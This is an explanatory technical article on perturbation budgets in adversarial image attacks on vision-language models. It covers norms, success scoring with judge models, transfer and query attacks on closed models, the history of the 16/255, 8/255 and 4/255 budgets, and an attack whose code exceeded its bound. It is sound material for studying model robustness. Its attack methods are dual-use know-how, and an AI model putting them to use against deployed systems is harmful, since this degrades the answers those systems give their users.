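# Perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks on vision-language models

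## How an altered image changes what a vision-language model says

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a question about the image, and produces text. An adversarial attack alters the image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong reply or the one the attacker wanted. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest alteration allowed. Researchers usually state it as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. At 255/255, the attacker could replace the photograph with a different one, so an attack's success rate means little without its budget.

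### From pixels to text

A vision-language model receives a colour photograph as an array of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives the array's size as height × width × colour channels, so a 336 by 336 pixel image in red, green and blue has 338,688 values. In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns this array into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the image's content). A projector then converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the reply.

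The usual example of a vision encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one for images and one for captions, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which gave over a billion mismatched pairs. The resulting image vectors already align with language, so later builders could attach them to a language model with few extra components.

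*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model with a single trained matrix. The CLIP encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X), and the matrix W turns those into H = W·Z, a set of vectors that are each the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model in effect receives the image as extra words in the prompt. The successor LLaVA-1.5, a standard subject of robustness experiments, uses a two-layer network instead of the matrix. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), its encoder divides a 336 × 336 image into a 24 × 24 grid, and each of the 576 squares yields one visual token.

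The language model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text it has already written. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Changing the pixels changes the vectors, which changes these probabilities. If the model picks a different word early in the sentence, every later word depends on it, so the reply can be fluent and entirely wrong.

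Most of the damage seems to occur before the language model processes the image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and compared the projector's output vectors for the attacked and original images. Their cosine similarity was about 0.53, and adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.71. In a version of the model trained to resist attacks, the similarity stayed near 0.95.

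This layout is still in use. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a vision encoder and a projector, plus a step between them that merges each 3 × 3 block of features. The model in *PACE* (2026) is an exception, with no separate vision encoder and only a thin layer that turns raw image patches into tokens for one shared network. Attacks that rely on many models sharing a CLIP-like encoder would presumably be less effective against such a model, though an attacker with the weights could still compute gradients from the text back to the pixels.

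### Why the search runs over pixels

Those gradients make images attractive to an attacker. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the model's output fits a reference text. Its gradient lists, for each of the 338,688 pixel values, how much the loss would change if that value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so the attacker learns at once whether to raise or lower each value.

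Words have no such list, at least not directly. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that nobody can take a gradient with respect to a discrete input. No word lies 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Small edits to text can also change its meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that perturbing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Inserting "not" into a sentence may change the correct answer, in which case a model that changes its answer has not made an error.

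Text is still vulnerable to attack. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) reports a gradient search over text that cut one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. Pixel values in a stored image are whole numbers, but the 256 levels are close enough together that a search can treat them as continuous. The attacker only has to keep the result in the valid range by clipping any value outside 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

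### Kinds of attack

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by changing a real input in a small, well-crafted way to cause a wrong output. The change is called the perturbation, δ. If x is the original image, the model receives x + δ.

An adversarial trigger is an input pattern that reliably makes a model give a wrong or chosen output. The attacker finds it by searching for a pattern that works on a trained model nobody has tampered with, leaving the weights unchanged. The word "trigger" is also used for backdoors, where the attacker first picks a pattern, such as a small coloured square, and then tampers with the training data until the model responds to it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) classifies training-time poisoning as a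 separate family, with 11 of the 65 works it tabulates. Perturbation budgets apply to triggers found by search.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output. For a photograph of a bus, a caption about a fruit stall or a dog would count. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder because nearly every possible output is a failure.

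The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients exactly. Without the weights, the attacker can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the closed one. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and tested the resulting images on 15 other models. In a query attack, the attacker submits many altered images to the closed model and works out from the replies which alterations help.

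Papers often call both "black-box". Malik and colleagues also use the term for a test in which the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only the random noise that the defender adds to each image. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access; the rest are mixed or in between.

### Scoring free text

A vision-language model's answer can be partly right, unlike an image classifier's single label, which is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore need a rule for what counts as a successful attack on a vision-language model, and they have not agreed on one.

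For untargeted attacks, researchers usually measure how much the model's performance drops. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same image, and higher scores mean closer matches. Malik and colleagues report that a white-box attack at 8/255 lowered the CIDEr score of LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder from 121.3 to 6.3 on 500 COCO images. The same attack lowered its accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions with known answers, from 75.5% to 26.3%. Neither measure uses a threshold or records what the model wrote instead.

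Targeted attacks on closed models mostly rely on another language model as judge. In the protocol that Yuan and colleagues follow, the attacked model describes two images, the altered one and the target image whose content the attacker wanted it to describe. A judge, GPT-4o, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold. As a cross-check they count how many keywords from the target's description turn up in the other one. Here is a single attack on a single model, GPT-5.4, at a fixed budget of 16/255:

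| Criterion for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, threshold 0.3 | 75.4% |
| Judge's rating, threshold 0.5 | 44.5% |
| Judge's rating, threshold 0.7 | 26.8% |
| Judge's rating, threshold 0.9 | 3.8% |
| At least one target keyword | 73% |
| A majority of target keywords | 52% |
| Every target keyword | 20% |

The rubric given to the judge describes ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". Yuan and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold for success in their main results, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) counts any rating of 0.3 or higher as a success. A comparison of their headline success rates therefore reflects the difference in thresholds as much as the difference in attacks.

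A lenient threshold can also count matches that the attack did not cause. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks on 12 of their models. On 11 of those models, none of the attacks scored above 2% at a threshold of 0.5. On the twelfth, Gemma-3-27B, they scored between 9% and 16% at that threshold and between 54% and 68% at 0.3. Gemma's descriptions may overlap with the target's often enough to pass regardless of the attack. This seems likelier than all four attacks hitting a weakness peculiar to Gemma. Scoring the unaltered images in the same way would settle the question.

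The measured success rate also depends on the judge. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave the same captions to two additional judges at a threshold of 0.5. On the first of five target models, an earlier method called M-Attack had a success rate of 18.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 25.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper's own method ranked first on all five targets under both judges, so rankings within one paper seem to depend less on the judge than absolute success rates do.

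Other design choices are easier to miss. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) limits each description to 20 words and tells the judge to ignore fine detail, which leaves less room for two descriptions to conflict. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asks the attacked model whether an image and a text match, and counts the answer "mismatch" as success. An attack can meet this criterion by breaking the link between image and text, without introducing any particular new content.

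### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

The field began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They altered ordinary photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

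Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial examples also worked on networks with different layers or different training data. Later transfer attacks build on this finding.

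Their search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step, which computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The paper's well-known illustration shows a panda, a faint pattern of coloured noise, and the sum of the two. The sum still looks like a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network rescales pixel values.

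Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can be enough because networks behave almost linearly, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear sum. If a unit adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m, then moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A LLaVA-1.5 image has 338,688 values, so moving each by 1/255 of its range changes the sum by about 1,328 times m. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically change by about 2.3 times m.

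The one-step method also turned the problem round. Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the outcome and minimised the size of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size and looked for the worst outcome, and most later work has kept that form. For a vision-language model with image x, prompt p and correct reply y, the attacker's problem is:

**maximise L(x + δ, p, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

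Here L is the loss, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct reply, summed over its tokens. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. Most of this research uses the largest change to any single pixel value. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired reply and minimises L instead.

A larger ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but also makes the change easier for a person to see, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes for one-step attacks on classifiers. The result also depends on computation, because nobody can find the worst-case change exactly for a deep network. Searches such as projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the change back within the budget after each, only approximate it, and a more thorough search can find a more damaging change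 with the same ε. When Malik and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 but attacked again with several reference captions and higher numerical precision, the captioning score fell from 6.3 to 1.6.

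## What a budget measures

A budget combines a number with a norm, and the number means little without the norm. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common input size for vision encoders, has 150,528 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 5 under the L0 norm allows five of them to change. Under the L2 norm, the same budget allows every value to change by about 3/255. Under the L∞ norm, it allows any image, because no value can change by more than 1.

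### The images each norm allows

The L∞ norm is the largest |δᵢ|, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value. A budget of ε allows every image whose values all lie within ε of the original's. These images fill a box around the original with sides of length 2ε, cut off where a value would leave the valid range. At 8/255, each stored value can take up to 17 levels, which are the original, the eight above it and the eight below. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 can change at once and in any combination. Brightening the whole photograph by eight levels gives the same L∞ norm as adding a fine checkerboard of plus and minus eight, though the results look different.

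The L2 norm, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is the straight-line distance between two images, so the allowed images form a ball. The attacker can use the budget on large changes in a few places or small changes everywhere.

The L0 norm counts the values that change and ignores by how much. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the count. Some papers count pixels and others count colour values, so their counts for the same perturbation can differ by a factor of up to three. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of the choice of norm with a photograph of an ox. An L∞ attack made a classifier label it "traffic light" but left visible noise in the smooth sky. An L0 attack could keep its changes in the grass, where the texture hid them.

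An attack that perturbs several types of input at once, such as image, audio and text, needs a separate budget for each. Jain and colleagues write these budgets as εᵢ. A pixel budget and a limit on changed words cannot be converted to a common scale.

In a patch attack, the attacker picks a region, often a small square, and may change only the pixels inside it, but to any values. The budget limits the patch's area, because the L∞ norm can reach 255/255 whatever the patch's size. A 50 × 50 patch on a 224 × 224 image covers 5% of the pixels, or 7,500 values across the three color channels. The perturbation's L2 norm can reach √7,500, or about 87, which is about seven times the most that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows over the whole image.

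A region-weighted limit lies between the box and the patch. The attacker or the researcher assigns each value a weight mᵢ, and the limit becomes

**|δᵢ| ≤ ε·mᵢ**

A weighted budget limits the change at each pixel to ε times that pixel's weight in a map m. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary L∞ limit. If ε = 1 and the weights are 1 inside a square and 0 outside it, the budget describes a patch. Intermediate weights can allow more change in textured areas than in smooth ones. The largest possible L2 norm is ε‖m‖₂, so a map with weight 1 on a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere gives half the maximum L2 norm of a map with weight 1 everywhere. Readers need the map as well as ε, because if a researcher rescales uneven weights to average 1, some of them exceed 1 and the true L∞ norm can be well above the quoted ε.

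### Converting between norms

If all n values move by the full ε, the L2 norm is √(n·ε²) = ε√n. The same L∞ budget therefore corresponds to a larger L2 norm on a larger image:

| Image | Colour values | Largest L2 norm at 1/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 2.3 | 18.3 | 36.5 |

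An L2 budget of 12.2 on a 224 × 224 image includes every perturbation allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255, but it also allows a 7 × 7 square to turn from black to white. That changes 147 values by 1, which gives an L2 norm of √147, or about 12.1, and would require an L∞ budget of 255/255. An attack that succeeds within 8/255 therefore also succeeds within the L2 budget, but one that succeeds within the L2 budget may exceed 8/255. Similarly, a certified L2 radius, the size below which a proof rules out any change of output, covers an L∞ budget only if the whole L∞ box fits inside the L2 ball.

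In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) compare attacks across norms by setting ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p) for an image with d values, so the L2 budget is √d times the L∞ budget. This scaling keeps the ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation constant, so they suggest it could match a constant threshold of human perception. They leave open which norm reflects perception best. In their experiments, networks trained against L∞ attacks gave almost the same curves after rescaling as networks trained against L2 attacks.

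### Why small changes add up

A score that depends linearly on the pixel values has the form s = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b, where the weights gᵢ make up the gradient of s. For a vision-language model captioning a picture of a bus, s could be the score for "bus" as the next word minus the score for "dog". The caption goes wrong when s falls below zero.

A perturbation changes s by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and under an L∞ budget no term can be larger than ε|gᵢ|. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues reaches that limit in every term at once, so the largest possible drop is

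**ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁**

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

Suppose the margin s is 3 and every |gᵢ| is 0.001. Turning a single value from black to white would change s by only 0.001. But ‖g‖₁ is 150.5, so the attacker needs an ε of just 3/150.5 ≈ 0.020, or about 5/255. (Exactly 5/255 gives a drop of 2.95, so an attacker restricted to whole levels would need 6/255.)

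With random signs, the typical effect is ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.0077, which is 388 times smaller than the chosen perturbation's effect. Random signs would typically need an ε of nearly 8 to move s by 3, which is about eight times the full range of a pixel value.

The same reasoning gives the worst case for other norms. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and shifts s by ε‖g‖₂. Under an L0 budget of k values, the attacker picks the k values with the most effect and moves each as far as the valid range allows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that, in general, an attack of size ε in the Lp norm raises a network's loss by about ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm, so L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual.

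Because of this pairing, the budget that an attack needs depends on how the gradient is spread over the image. The table compares the example above with a second image, in which 1,500 values have |gᵢ| = 0.05 and the rest have no effect:

| Budget needed to lower s by 3 | Even gradient | Concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.020 (5.1/255) | 0.040 (10.2/255) |
| L2 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| L0, if each value can move by the full range | 3,000 values | 60 values |

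The second image needs twice the L∞ budget of the first but a fifth of the L2 budget and a fiftieth of the L0 budget, so which image is more robust depends on the norm.

The formula is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is linear up to its final step, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. That budget, about 64/255, is far larger than is usual for photographs, but these images have only 784 values, nearly all close to black or white.

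Random noise is also a poor substitute for chosen noise in training. The same researchers attacked a deep digit classifier, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training a classifier on images with random noise of plus or minus ε only reduced this to 86.2%, while training on images from the attack reduced it to 17.9%.

### Where the linear picture fails

The formula ε‖g‖₁ uses the gradient at the original image. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the formula is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations.

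*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks consist of piecewise-linear units, so the space of images divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each region. If the linear explanation were true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, with more region boundaries along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. It concludes that the assumption is false.

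That conclusion seems too strong, because a boundary matters only if the gradient changes much when the image crosses it, and counting boundaries does not measure that change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, using several training methods at many strengths. At a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a network's average gradient norm almost completely determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of the training method. First-order effects therefore explain most of the damage at that size. But 0.5% is 1.3/255, and an attack at 8/255 moves each value six times as far, so the gradient can change more along the way.

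The formula can also overstate the damage. Pixel values at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that when there are many possible answers, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all of them.

Vision-language models may also fail in ways that are poorly described as a sum of many small effects. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied the linear steps inside three such models. Each step amplifies some directions of its input and nearly erases others. An existing attack, designed only to make the internal vectors differ from the original ones, also turned them towards the nearly erased directions at some layers, though not at the attention layers, so the network lost information about the image. When the researchers designed the attack to turn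 the vectors this way, it became much stronger on Qwen2.5-VL and slightly stronger on Gemma 3. The attacker still follows a gradient, so small changes still add up, but the final score's gradient at the original image may be a poor predictor of their combined effect.

### The effect of image size

For a fixed budget, the shift in a unit's output grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, according to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They corrected the earlier reasoning of Goodfellow and colleagues that the shift grows in proportion to that number, which would mean larger images need much smaller budgets. Engineers start a network's training with smaller weights where a unit has more inputs, so that its output keeps the same variance. A unit with d inputs starts with weights of typical size 1/√d, and adding up d of them gives a shift proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. Going from 224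 to 336 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 2.25 and the shift by 1.5.

They proved the √d law for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The proof assumes that:

- the weights have an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated;
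- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, regardless of the weights;
- the units form layers that no path crosses twice;
- every pixel value has the same pattern of connections to the output (this one is needed for norms other than L2).

These conditions roughly hold before training but fail afterwards. The theorems also leave out residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Transformers used as vision encoders have both residual connections and attention.

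The researchers tested whether the law still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Enlarging adds no information, and accuracy was the same at every size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew as √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Training on attacked images weakened the dependence on size, and strong enough training of this kind removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

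Shafahi and colleagues asked a different question: how much vulnerability can no classifier avoid? In their setting, an image is a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier must assign a label to every point. The images of class c follow a probability density that never exceeds some number U_c. If the classifier gives class c at most half of the cube, then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

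**1 − U_c·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)**

The proof uses a fact about high-dimensional geometry that is easiest to picture on a sphere. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.97% of the surface lies inside the region or within 1% of the radius from it. Almost every point is therefore close to a point with another label, whatever the shape of the boundary.

How much this implies for photographs depends on U_c. Its smallest value is 1, which occurs when a class is spread evenly over the whole cube and its images look like television static. An L2 budget of 1 then reaches 99.97% of images, with an average change of less than one grey level. If the class instead fills a smaller cube, with each value confined to half of its range, U_c is 2^150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129, which is equivalent to moving every value by 85/255.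 Real photographs are more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

For L∞ budgets, the theorem is weak even in the favourable case, and a better proof would not help much. If a classifier splits images at mid-grey on a single pixel value, only about 6% of evenly spread images could cross the split at a budget of 8/255. The theorem is stronger for L0 budgets. For an evenly spread class, changing 1,000 of the 150,528 values is enough for at least 99.7% of images.

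Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that image datasets do not meet these assumptions, because their densities become more sharply peaked as images grow. Shafahi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a b × b block, and proved that the unavoidable L2 budget grows by exactly a factor of b, which leaves the change per value the same in L∞ terms. Ordinary classifiers became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but classifiers trained on attacked images followed the predicted scaling. Variety in the images mattered more than size. A CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable than a classifier for digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although the two kinds of image have nearly the same number of values.

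Both groups found that larger inputs make ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable and that training against attacks can remove most of the effect. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights and lists earlier results for trained two-layer networks. None of these theorems covers a vision-language model, so the factor of 1.5 between 224 and 336 pixels is a rough expectation at best.

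### Units, rounding and resizing

The arithmetic so far uses pixel values from 0 to 1. Before an image enters a network, software usually normalises these values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation σ. A budget of 0.031 is 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, but if σ is 0.2, a budget of 0.031 in normalised units is only 1.6/255 on that scale.

One paper can use both kinds of unit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the size of their test attacks as a percentage of the pixel range but the strength of their training in normalised units, with a note to multiply by 0.2 to convert them. The panda example's 0.007 is also easy to misread. It is one grey level in that network's own units, but a reader who assumes a 0–1 scale would take it for 1.8/255.

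An ordinary image file cannot store fractions of a grey level, which is also a problem for attacks with budgets near one level. *DMS* (2024) describes how rounding or truncating fractional values when saving the image can make an attack fail, and proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used seven L∞ budgets in this range, from 0.002 to 0.005, to attack 100 photographs paired with the question "What is shown in the image?" The word overlap between Qwen2.5-VL's replies to the attacked and original images, where 1 means identical replies, fell to 0.196 at a budget of 0.002 and to 0.010 at 0.005.

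The paper's description of the experiments gives these budgets without units. On a 0–1 scale, 0.002 is 0.51 of a grey level, 0.003 is 0.77 and 0.005 is 1.3. In normalised units with σ = 0.2, 0.002 would be a tenth of a grey level. The published algorithm keeps each value within the budget of its original value, but does not round the result or keep it between 0 and 1.

If the budgets are on a 0–1 scale and the original's pixel values are whole numbers, rounding would erase any change of less than half a level and turn a change of 0.51 levels into a full level. The largest change would then be 1/255 for all seven budgets. An attack found at a budget of 0.002 might still work after saving, but its largest change would be almost twice that budget. In general, the original is the only image within a budget below 1/255 that an 8-bit file can store at that resolution.

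This means the results do not yet show what an attacker could do with an image file. Saving the images, reloading them and repeating the measurement would settle that. The limitation does not undermine the study's account of what happens inside the models, since a researcher with white-box access can feed in fractional values directly.

At 8/255, rounding should matter much less. The limits fall on whole levels, so rounding cannot push a value past them. The rounding errors also behave much like random noise and mostly cancel.

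Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, at a minimum, a classifier should not respond to a perturbation if every change it makes is smaller than the sensor or file format can record. This gives a principled lower end for L∞ budgets, but no upper end.

Resizing an image for the encoder can change the norm of the perturbation. If software shrinks a 448 × 448 file to 224 × 224 by averaging each 2 × 2 block, the L∞ norm cannot grow, because the average of four changes within ε is also within ε. The norm can fall to zero if the changes cancel in every block. Some other methods, such as bicubic resizing, give certain pixels negative weights and can enlarge a change slightly. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks halves the L2 norm of a perturbation that is constant within each block.

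Averaging also makes changes smaller than one level possible again. Raising one pixel of a four-pixel block by one level raises the average by a quarter of a level. A half-level change at the encoder's input can therefore come from an ordinary file, even though the L∞ norm measured on the file is 1/255. A reported budget needs to include where it was measured, on the file or at the encoder's input.

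Some vision-language models cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile along with a shrunken copy of the whole picture. A 672 × 672 picture gives four tiles of 336 × 336. An L∞ budget of 8/255 sets the same per-pixel limit in every tile, but the largest possible L2 norm over the whole picture is 36.5, twice that of a single tile. If the researcher fixes the L2 budget instead and the attacker spreads it evenly, the perturbation in each tile has an L2 norm of half the budget. The perturbation also reaches the encoder at two scales, so a fine pattern that works in the tiles may average out in the shrunken copy.

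### An attack that overstepped its bound

Even a clearly stated budget is an unreliable measure of an attack if the search exceeds it. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence for image classifiers that combines predictions from several network layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that attacks within a budget of 8/255 cut the defence's accuracy to nearly zero.

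Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to an error in the attack's code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each limited to changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but from the second round on, the starting image was the previous round's altered output. When Fort ran the code, the perturbation's L∞ norm was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could take it to 160/255. An example image at 83/255 shows obvious noise.

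Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reports that, with the bound enforced, the attack lowers the defence's accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The defence still loses most of its accuracy, so the main criticism stands, but the earlier result of "nearly zero" resulted from the larger budget.

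Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded attacks. This is consistent with the 14%, because Fort tested a much stronger version of the defence than the demonstration model that Zhang and colleagues had attacked. Fort's search may also have been less thorough, which would raise the measured accuracy. Fort adds that a lecture audience, given a short list of classes, misread two of the correctly bounded images in the same way as the model, so even a change of 8/255 may sometimes alter what a small picture appears to show.

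The corrected paper recommends saving the attacked images to disk and checking them against the originals with a separate script. The check is independent of the search code, and it measures the perturbation after rounding.

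## How researchers choose the number

Most papers use a customary bound of 16/255, 8/255 or 4/255, and sometimes as little as 1/255 in work on CLIP. The larger values come from research on image classifiers, where early users justified them briefly or not at all.

### The origins of 16/255

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at budgets from 2 to 128 levels. A one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy on 50,000 images even at the smallest budget. Raising the budget made little further difference until about 32 levels. At 128 levels, accuracy was almost zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either. Attacks that took many small steps did more damage with less visible noise.

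The researchers used 16 levels or fewer in the rest of their experiments. They justified this limit by saying that people would see such a change "as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and that the attacks already succeeded often within that range. They cited no test with viewers to support the first claim. The second is about what the attacker needs and has no bearing on whether the change is small.

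The following year, Google Brain made 16 levels the upper limit in a public contest at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organisers split the images into batches of 100 and randomly gave each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels. They also clipped every altered image to its budget, so no team could gain by exceeding it. Each final score combined results from all four budgets, which average 10 levels.

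*CAAD 2018*, a paper on transferable attacks, describes contest rules with the same range of 4 to 16 levels and explains that the limit is meant to keep distortions "visually imperceptible". This is a stronger claim than the one from 2016, under which people might see some noise.

The budget also affected how teams designed their attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), from the team that won both attack tracks, describes a targeted attack that used one set of surrogate models for budgets below 8 levels and another for larger ones. Transfer attacks on vision-language models often use the contest's maximum budget for every image, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-5.4.

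### 8/255 and 4/255

The usual source for 8/255 is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They trained classifiers on attacked images, using a budget of 8 levels for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.3, or about 77/255, for handwritten digits. They wrote that the allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity between images", but did not explain why 8 levels would do that. They also tested the trained networks at other budgets and under the L2 norm.

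The 8/255 budget may have lasted partly because it lets a benchmark rank defences, which is impossible at a budget where every defence fails. Under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy, down from 87.3% on unaltered images, which left room for later defences to do better or worse.

Qin, Martens and colleagues tested three defences on ImageNet in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). At 16/255, none kept more than 7.5% accuracy. At 4/255, now the customary budget for ImageNet robustness benchmarks, their own method kept 47.0%, and the two others kept 39.7% and 38.9%. That 47.0% was the best ImageNet result at 4/255 in 2019, and it almost equalled the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in 2017. Defenders seem to have settled on budgets at which their best methods classified about half the images correctly.

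Qin and colleagues argued that 16/255 was too large because an adversarial change should, by definition, be imperceptible. In images attacked at 16/255, they saw what looked like parts of other objects laid over the original. If the picture does show parts of another object, a model that reports that object has not clearly made an error.

This evidence is thin, because the researchers relied on their own inspection and had just seen every defence fail at that budget. Their description and the "small noise" of 2016 may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier, while Qin and colleagues were studying classifiers trained to resist attack and presumably took their images from attacks on those. An attacker may have to draw something like a real object to fool a classifier trained this way, whereas fine noise is enough to fool an ordinary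 one. What a viewer sees at 16/255 would then depend on the model under attack as well as the size of the budget.

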